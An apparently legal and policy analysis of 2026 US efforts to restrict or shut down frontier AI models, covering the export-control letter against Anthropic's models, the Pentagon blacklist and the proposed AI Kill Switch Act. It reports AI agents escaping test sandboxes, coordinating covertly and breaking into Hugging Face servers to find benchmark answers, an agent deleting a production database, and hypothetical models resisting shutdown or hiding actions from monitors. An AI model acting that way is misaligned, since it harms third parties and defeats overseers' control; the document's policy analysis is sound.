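Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials on June 11, during a call he had scheduled to discuss something else. Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Nolan (2026) sets out the competing reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

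Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent part of the next day on calls with senior officials. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, points out that people open accounts with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with cheap software. Even an accurate location would not have identified foreigners living in the United States. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users and left its other models running.

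More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on June 14 asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained shut off.

He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these models and ones it had not yet built, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government could reimpose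 them on the basis of an unpublished judgment, as it did at the start of the episode.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards. The argument is over what they reached on the other side.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone make a cyber weapon work. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation, and that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

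Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the weaknesses it exposed minor. A person familiar with the company said the government had given it 90 minutes to pull the model and had not mentioned a national security threat before then. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that no developer could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

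Anthropic later published its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank.

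These results are good evidence that the material in Amazon's report was not unusually dangerous, but they do not show what a determined attacker might have obtained by taking the same method further. Anthropic also chose and ran the tests, and Moussouris saw the research because the company showed it to her. The government's case is even harder to assess because it has published no evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but its sources could not explain the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

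Anthropic trained a new filter anyway, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the government's testers at CAISI evaluated both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Companies normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence. The department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective at once and without public comment. It has sent such letters to chip companies to stop sales to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

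Lutnick cited two grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a clause in the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the clause before. The other was a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

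The second ground fits the fear that a hostile state would use the models for hacking, but it does not explain why the order applied to Canadian lawyers as well as Russian officers. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that rule to every foreign person worldwide.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, even though the designs never leave the building. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so an Anthropic employee with a green card could keep using the models, but a colleague on a visa could not. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the flaw may have lost access.

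### Is using a hosted model an export?

Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights fits the deemed-export rule fairly well, because the weights are the technology itself. The rule fits less clearly when someone uses a hosted model, one that runs on servers its developer controls or rents, because the customer receives answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code.

The department's past positions favor Anthropic's customers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. In 2016 it added that "potential access" to technology did not count as a release of it.

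Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. The government's most likely argument is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, access looks more like a transfer.

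But export law already deals with a similar case. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export. If the risk of reconstruction is too remote to matter, the risk of distillation probably is too.

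A second argument is that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not name a controlled item that the answers would help anyone build. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters did not work. The legal question therefore depends again on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

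Export law had not traditionally covered the remote use of controlled American technology, so in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such use. Its supporters were mainly worried about advanced chips. A Chinese company needed a licence to import one, but could rent time on the same chip in another country's data center and use it over the internet. The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

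This is evidence against the government but not proof, because members of Congress sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. Still, it is hard to see why BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, would need a new statute to control remote use of a chip but not remote use of a model.

The government had a reasonable case for controlling foreign employees' access to the weights, a weak case for restricting foreign customers who only typed in questions, and almost no case for applying a rule about hostile intelligence services to the whole world. Rozenshtein viewed the legal framework more favorably, calling it "facially plausible", partly because he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter.

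No judge had settled whether the controls were legal by the time they ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that a decision this important needed clear authority from Congress and that federal law protects the flow of "informational materials" across borders. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Anthropic never sued over the letter. It was preparing to go public and wanted its products back quickly, and it got them back through negotiation in less than three weeks. An order on doubtful legal ground can therefore work if the company would rather settle than wait for a court.

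### The criticisms and the defense

Critics objected most to the lack of a standard. Hoefer (2026) pointed out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI could already measure a model's capabilities, but nobody had published a rule saying which results would lead to which restrictions. He distinguished two possible rules. The government could act only when a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, or whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

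The first rule would have favored Anthropic, whose whole defense was that other models could do the same things. The second would cover nearly every advanced model. Hoefer thought the second rule had more merit than its critics admit, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. He objected that the government was choosing between the two rules in individual letters, without saying so.

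The letter also went to only one company, which was already fighting the administration in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic's models, and suggested that public guidance would end the speculation about its motives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to that speculation by using the order to celebrate throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

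An administration official gave Axios a less personal explanation, saying that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. This sounds like Hoefer's first rule, but it compares the models as a whole, while Anthropic's tests compared what the jailbreak had produced.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the process before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he suggested CAISI had done. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not given the letter the formal review they would give an export licence application, and said the law did not require one.

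Members of both parties were uneasy, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters were replacing rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

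Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next company submit its model voluntarily. Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June 2 order. Trump had expressly made that review optional, but Kessler, who would impose any penalty, seemed to think companies could face one for refusing it.

Other companies seem to have taken note of the letter to Anthropic. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no law obliged it to agree. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". It is impossible to say how far the letter influenced OpenAI, but the government had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a company that argued with it.

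The strongest point in the government's favor is the need for speed. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, months of public rulemaking would have been useless. Officials had no AI statute to turn to, so in June 2026 they had to choose between persuading Anthropic and cutting off access for every foreigner. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and on June 10 Amodei had called for such a power, with testing by outside experts. But the company objected that this power should come from a statute with a fair and open process.

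### The Pentagon's blacklist

Hegseth's remark referred to a dispute over a different borrowed power. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked it to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for either.

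On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is indispensable. Forcing the company to keep a model running would also have been the reverse of the June order, in which Lutnick forced a model off. Biden had used the same Act only to require reporting.

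On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth chose to blacklist the company, announcing that defense contractors could no longer do business with it. Formal letters followed on March 3. No American company had been designated a supply chain risk before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The government uses its power as a customer when it makes a designation, which does not switch off a model or give its maker an order. But a ban on all business with defense contractors would go well beyond the government's own purchases, because many of Anthropic's commercial customers also sell to the Pentagon.

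Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company.

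The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) reasoned that Anthropic trains limits into Claude, that these limits had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as intended in a military operation. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

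The judges were partly answering different questions. Lin considered sweeping measures against Anthropic's whole business, while the appeals court considered whether the Pentagon could keep one product out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. They also disagreed about the risk. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The appeals court looked at the model's training as a whole. By its reasoning, almost any AI model trained to refuse some requests could be a supply-chain risk.

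Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

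## The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals, July to December 2026

On July 23, 2026, about three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). They chose for their own bill a label that Lieberman's opponents had used against him. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down one of its most powerful AI models.

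### Which models and companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. For the act to apply, the company must also operate the system, or a product that contains it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company that offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

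Read literally, the revenue test requires the $500 million to come from the covered technology itself. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer would be exempt from the act for the rest of 2026, when the model's dangers were least familiar. The sponsors can hardly have intended this, and the department would probably avoid it by treating a company's successive models as one technology, but a company fighting an order could argue for the literal reading.

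The secretary's department would also have to update the act's definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would weigh the burden on small businesses, the risks to national security, and how a developer makes its model weights available. These updates would let the law keep up with the technology, but they could also let the secretary extend the shutdown power to companies that Congress never discussed.

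The bill doesn't cover open-weight models for now. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that they were "a difficult problem", because a developer can't repair copies that other people have changed. He left open adding them to an alert system later (interview reprinted by Lieu's office in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### What a company would have to be able to do

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to take four steps:

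- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that look dangerous
- shut the model down

CISA would have only 90 days to write the detailed rule, though it has spent more than four years on its rule for reporting cyber attacks. The bill would require CISA to consider, but not adopt, a graduated scheme in which a company might first slow the model or disable one capability, and move customers to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider whether such steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

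The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds.

| Covered incident | Harm required | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down | None | A coding agent rewrites the script that engineers use to stop it |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | An agent that runs a hospital's supplies cancels a vital drug, and patients die |
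| A model hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | A model deletes log entries that would show what it did |
| Loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that nobody intended | None | An agent told to speed up a website switches off its security checks |

Only one of the four requires harm. AI agents often do things nobody asked for, so the loss-of-control clause could cover many small failures. In his op-ed *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Congressman Lieu describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then wrote that it should have asked first. If that agent ran on a covered model, the model's developer would arguably have had to file a report, and the secretary could have issued an order.

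The reporting duty could also discourage companies from checking their models for problems. A company with good monitoring will catch its models hiding things more often than a careless one, and so will have more to report. The 15-day deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that doesn't look has no deadline to meet. The bill does give companies some encouragement to report, by keeping the reports out of public records and telling the department to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine.

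### Orders, petitions and fines

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could include any of the four steps above, but the wording does not limit the secretary to them. This power does not depend on CISA's rule, so the secretary could apparently use it as soon as the bill became law, before any company had a legal duty to build the switch.

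Suppose a developer sells agents that book cargo for thousands of freight companies. On March 1 it discovers that the agents have been making unauthorized changes and deleting the records of them, and it reports this on March 16. At noon on March 18 the secretary orders it to turn the agents off for every customer.

The developer must do so as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn customers as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the department then checks. The developer has until noon on March 20 to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the petition does not pause the order. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is considered refused. The developer has until May 17, 60 days after the order was issued, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. Nothing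 in the bill stops the court from suspending the order while it decides, so the developer's best hope of quick relief would be an emergency request for a suspension. The freight companies whose trucks are idle have no right to petition.

An order under the bill has no expiration date, so the agents stay off until the secretary lifts it or a court intervenes. An order under the grid power, by contrast, lapses after 15 days unless officials renew it. Congress gets no advance notice and no vote. The secretary must send Congress a report "upon" an order, explaining the decision and the actions required, but the bill sets no deadline. The president has no formal role. The bill doesn't protect developers that comply from lawsuits or compensate their customers.

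After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company could be fined $2 million a day for a violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. These fines would probably deter even large developers, unlike the $5,000 maximum for a company under Section 706.

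### Would it have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, said the bill addressed both that intrusion and the problems that had led to the June controls on Anthropic's models. But the draft Lieu posted is stamped July 13. Hugging Face did not announce the intrusion until July 16, and OpenAI did not connect its models to it until July 20. The sponsors had therefore written the text before the intrusion they used to promote it became public.

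OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, inside isolated environments that were supposed to have no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on very hard tasks exploited a flaw in an internal software service to get online. They also used the service as a message board, although they were supposed to work separately. On July 10 one agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had left exposed. Over the next two days, agents looking for the answers to the test ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and collected more credentials.

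Whether the act would have applied depends first on which model carried out the intrusion. In their announcement, the sponsors blamed GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that Sol was due for public release on July 9. But the first disclosure by OpenAI (2026) had also named a more capable unreleased model, and on July 28 the company said this was a research prototype it never meant to release. In August OpenAI concluded that the prototype had driven most of the intrusion. Sol agents had reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

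The act covers only technology that a company offers to others, so it would not have covered the prototype. It could have covered Sol, the one model the sponsors named, provided the department did not read the revenue test literally.

Even for Sol, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because a break-in to another company's servers doesn't happen in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still working on a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had a good argument that the exclusion applied, and fines of $20 million a day would have given it a strong reason to make that argument. Broadband Breakfast's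 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out both problems.

The exclusion for unreleased models matters even more, because the trouble began earlier, during training. An agent left its first note for other agents on May 12, and another reached the internet without permission on May 26. OpenAI could not easily have called these training runs tests, but the models involved were not for sale. An internal team noticed some of this behavior in late May. If a reporting duty had covered internal models, officials might have learned of it in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

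A shutdown order would have come too late to make much difference. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on July 19, after a security alert, and then deactivated the prototype without government instruction. The company had a working off switch but took too long to realize it needed to use it.

The sponsors could fix the text fairly easily by covering models that a developer uses only internally and ending the testing exclusion when a test affects someone else's computers. The exclusion would also be an obstacle in later cases Lieu has cited, in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other companies' systems during testing. But a bill that covered internal models would regulate research, and Lieu has promised industry the opposite, telling CNBC that "we don't slow down how they build their models". The sponsors would have to choose between keeping that promise and writing a bill that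 covers the incident they cite.

The bill would not have covered the June episode either. Amazon's researchers had shown how a person could get past a safeguard, but no model had resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions or caused deaths. The bill lets the secretary act only after an incident "has occurred", so a fear of future misuse would not have been enough. It also leaves export law as it is, so officials without a covered incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's.

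### The coalition behind the bill

Five organizations endorsed the bill in the sponsors' announcement, and none of them develops frontier models. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). Its US director, Connor Leahy, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but wanted more done about the risk of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, which is also concerned with extreme risks, said the power to deactivate dangerous systems was necessary for national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI mostly made the simpler argument that no law requires a company to have a working off switch.

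Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, made a commercial case, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers would trust developers who could stop their own agents. Moran similarly said that AI should keep advancing while people kept control of it.

Some supporters described the bill as stronger than its text. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would let the government act when a deployed model posed a credible risk of catastrophe. In the text, "credible risk" appears only in the passage on the graduated scheme that CISA must consider. Lieu promised in his op-ed that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down "only when nothing less will do", but the bill requires only a proportionate response. A court would apply the words of the statute, so the sponsors should add that limit if they intend it.

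Lieu also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. This is strong support for the first half of the bill, but it does not show that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when a company must shut down its models.

The developers' position is less clear. Companies that host their own models can already cut off access, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so the duty to keep a switch would add little burden, but they have more to lose from the order. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* also carries a headline about an Anthropic co-founder who had suggested that an emergency off button could become mandatory. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, proposing that the government be able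 to block risky training.

### Objections and replies

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), published six days after the bill was introduced, opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. It argues that good science fiction makes bad policy. If hospitals and power companies came to depend on a model, an attacker who gained control of its kill switch could do a lot of damage.

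Under the bill, the government could not shut down a model remotely; a company's own engineers would carry out the order, using access they already need to run the service. The extra danger is therefore small for a company that can already shut down its models. That danger could grow if CISA's rule required every developer to build the same mechanism, because they would all share any flaw in it. The bill also doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so a switch might satisfy the law and still fail in an emergency.

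Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought the debate was misplaced. He told NBC that AI systems can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being turned off, and he wanted mandatory monitoring instead (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). His claim that AI can't grab computers was already doubtful, because in July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to an internal research cluster and to servers at Hugging Face. But the agents did not keep themselves running once OpenAI decided to stop them, and the long delay in noticing them supports Gates's preference for monitoring. A switch is still worth having, because monitoring is useful only if someone can act on what it finds.

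In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticized lawmakers for leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would operate the switch, what it would turn off, and when its use would be justified. They acknowledged the fear behind the bills, citing a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

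Lieu and Moran's bill leaves the decision to the secretary, who must first consult two other officials. It lists possible measures but doesn't limit the secretary to them. Its main weakness is that the secretary can issue an order over a loss of control that has harmed nobody, and the order has no end date. The president can fire the secretary, and in 2026 the administration had already blacklisted Anthropic during a contract dispute. A vague trigger would make it easier to punish a company in the name of safety. The company could go to court, but its model would probably be off while it waited for a ruling. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring serious harm, or an imminent risk of it, and by making orders lapse after a fixed period.

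Critics also say that existing law is enough. Lieu replied that the June order proved the opposite, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". He is right about the trade law, and his bill would at least let officials suspend particular accounts. He also compared an AI shutdown to recalls of contaminated food, unsafe toys and defective cars. The comparison justifies giving some official the power to withdraw a dangerous product, but shops can sell other toys the same afternoon that one is recalled, whereas every business that has built its work around a hosted model stops as soon as the company turns it off.

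TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised that worry about continuity four days after the bill was introduced. The bill's provisions on backups and earlier versions partly address it, but they are only things for CISA to consider. Customers who want to be safe would have to arrange a second supplier themselves.

The name also caused trouble abroad. Foreign governments that use American AI had noticed how suddenly Washington could restrict it. On July 22, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to a Politico story posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the next day. A statute with clear limits might reassure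 foreign customers more than diplomats could, but the posted text does not specify how an order should treat them.

### Other ways to stop an AI model

The Kill Switch Act deals with models after they have been released and something has gone wrong. Its main rivals differ mostly in when they would intervene.

| Proposal | What it would do | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act, Senator John Kennedy | Make developers build a way for people to shut a system down | In an emergency |
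| Stop Rogue AI Act, Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer | Set standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents and revoking their access | While agents are running |
| FRONTIER Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Oversee frontier developers and limit some state rules | Throughout development and use |
| Amodei's plan | Let the government block risky training | Before and during training |
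| OpenAI's proposal | Make labs agree on limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one | Before a more capable model |
| Ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development | Before the technology exists |

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside the companies, and imposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen the agents' message board in May, so this plan fits the Hugging Face case better than the Kill Switch Act does. It would also give officials far more influence over research. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June controls, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect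 the companies that ask for them. A large developer could absorb the cost of evaluators more easily than a new competitor, but the danger the plan addresses exists whether or not Anthropic would benefit.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on November 30 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. An agreement among companies would bind only those that joined it, unless Congress made it law.

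The Sanders–Casar proposal would avoid having to shut down a dangerous system by forbidding companies to build it. Superintelligence is hard to define in law, because a regulator would have to recognize it in advance and distinguish it from a very capable ordinary model. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The dispute over state laws could decide which of these bills advances. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI rules for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan published a summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but she had not yet released matching bill text. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace weaker state ones but rejects any bill that would prevent states from going further.

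Governor Gavin Newsom of California mandated an AI kill switch in September without waiting for the outcome, Charles (2026) reported in *Gavin Newsom Mandates AI 'Kill Switch' While Bashing Trump* for the conservative site Townhall. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown clause, in 2024.

In Britain, an amendment on shutting down data centers offered a different approach, because a government that controls the buildings doesn't need a developer's cooperation. According to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, arguing that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". The argument has some force, because a British order could not turn off a model in an American data center. It doesn't apply in the same way to the United States, where the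 leading American developers are subject to American law, though an American switch would not stop foreign models.

### From the Senate objection to the midterms

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his bill in mid-September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a sponsor of the 2020 bill to cut back Section 706, objected. According to Anadolu Agency, he warned that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understood the technology. The objection was not a vote on the bill's merits and shows only that one senator opposed it, though The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) treated it as a defeat for the bill.

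Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the main AI bills to move that month. Everett and Gold (2026) found in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the elections was essentially gone. Members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, and both parties were divided internally over how far to go, according to Touchberry (2026) in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*.

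In the November elections, Democrats won control of the House and Senate, starting in January 2027. On November 18, House Democrats chose Lieu as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. He wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act by the end of the year, but in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

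Lieu was already preparing a second bill. On December 1 he said he would publish legislation on AI testing and disclosure before the end of the year, with federal standards that states could strengthen (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." He wanted Congress to set broad principles and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements might soon be out of date. The Kill Switch Act already does this by letting the secretary redefine which companies it covers. Broad principles are safer in a testing requirement than in an emergency power, where vague wording lets an official turn something off.

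Getting Donald Trump's signature may be the main obstacle in the new Congress. Before the elections he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. He has not always been hostile to an off switch. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September he hinted at such a technology, saying that "we always have something to stop them". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

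## How far the internet record applies to AI law

The AI Kill Switch Act would add to officials' existing powers to cut off networks and AI models. The table compares it with Section 706 and the 2015 grid security emergency power, with the export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and with S. 3480, a 2010 Senate bill that never became law.

| | Section 706 | S. 3480 (2010) | Grid security emergency | Export-control letter (June 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act |
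|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Proclaimed threat of war for wired networks; any proclaimed emergency for radio | Attack on a listed system, under way or imminent | Attack or solar storm, under way or imminent | The department's own view of a security risk | A covered incident that has already happened |
| Who decides | President | President declares; a center director gives the orders | President declares; energy secretary gives the orders | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two officials |
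| Target | Wire facilities and radio stations | Owners of listed systems in any industry | Owners, users and operators of critical parts of the grid | One named company | Companies that offer the largest commercial models |
| Duration | Wire: until six months after the threat ends; radio: no fixed end | 30 days at a time; vote of Congress needed after 120 | 15 days at a time, with no limit on renewals | No end date; lifted after 18 days | No end date |
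| Notice to Congress | None under the section itself | Before any order, or as soon as possible | Prompt | None on public record | A report, with no deadline |
| Court review | No special route | No special route | No special route | Very limited | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
| Compensation or legal protection | Payment for use or control; unclear for closure | Protection from most lawsuits | Recovery of costs | None | None |
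| Limits on other powers | None | None | None | None | None |

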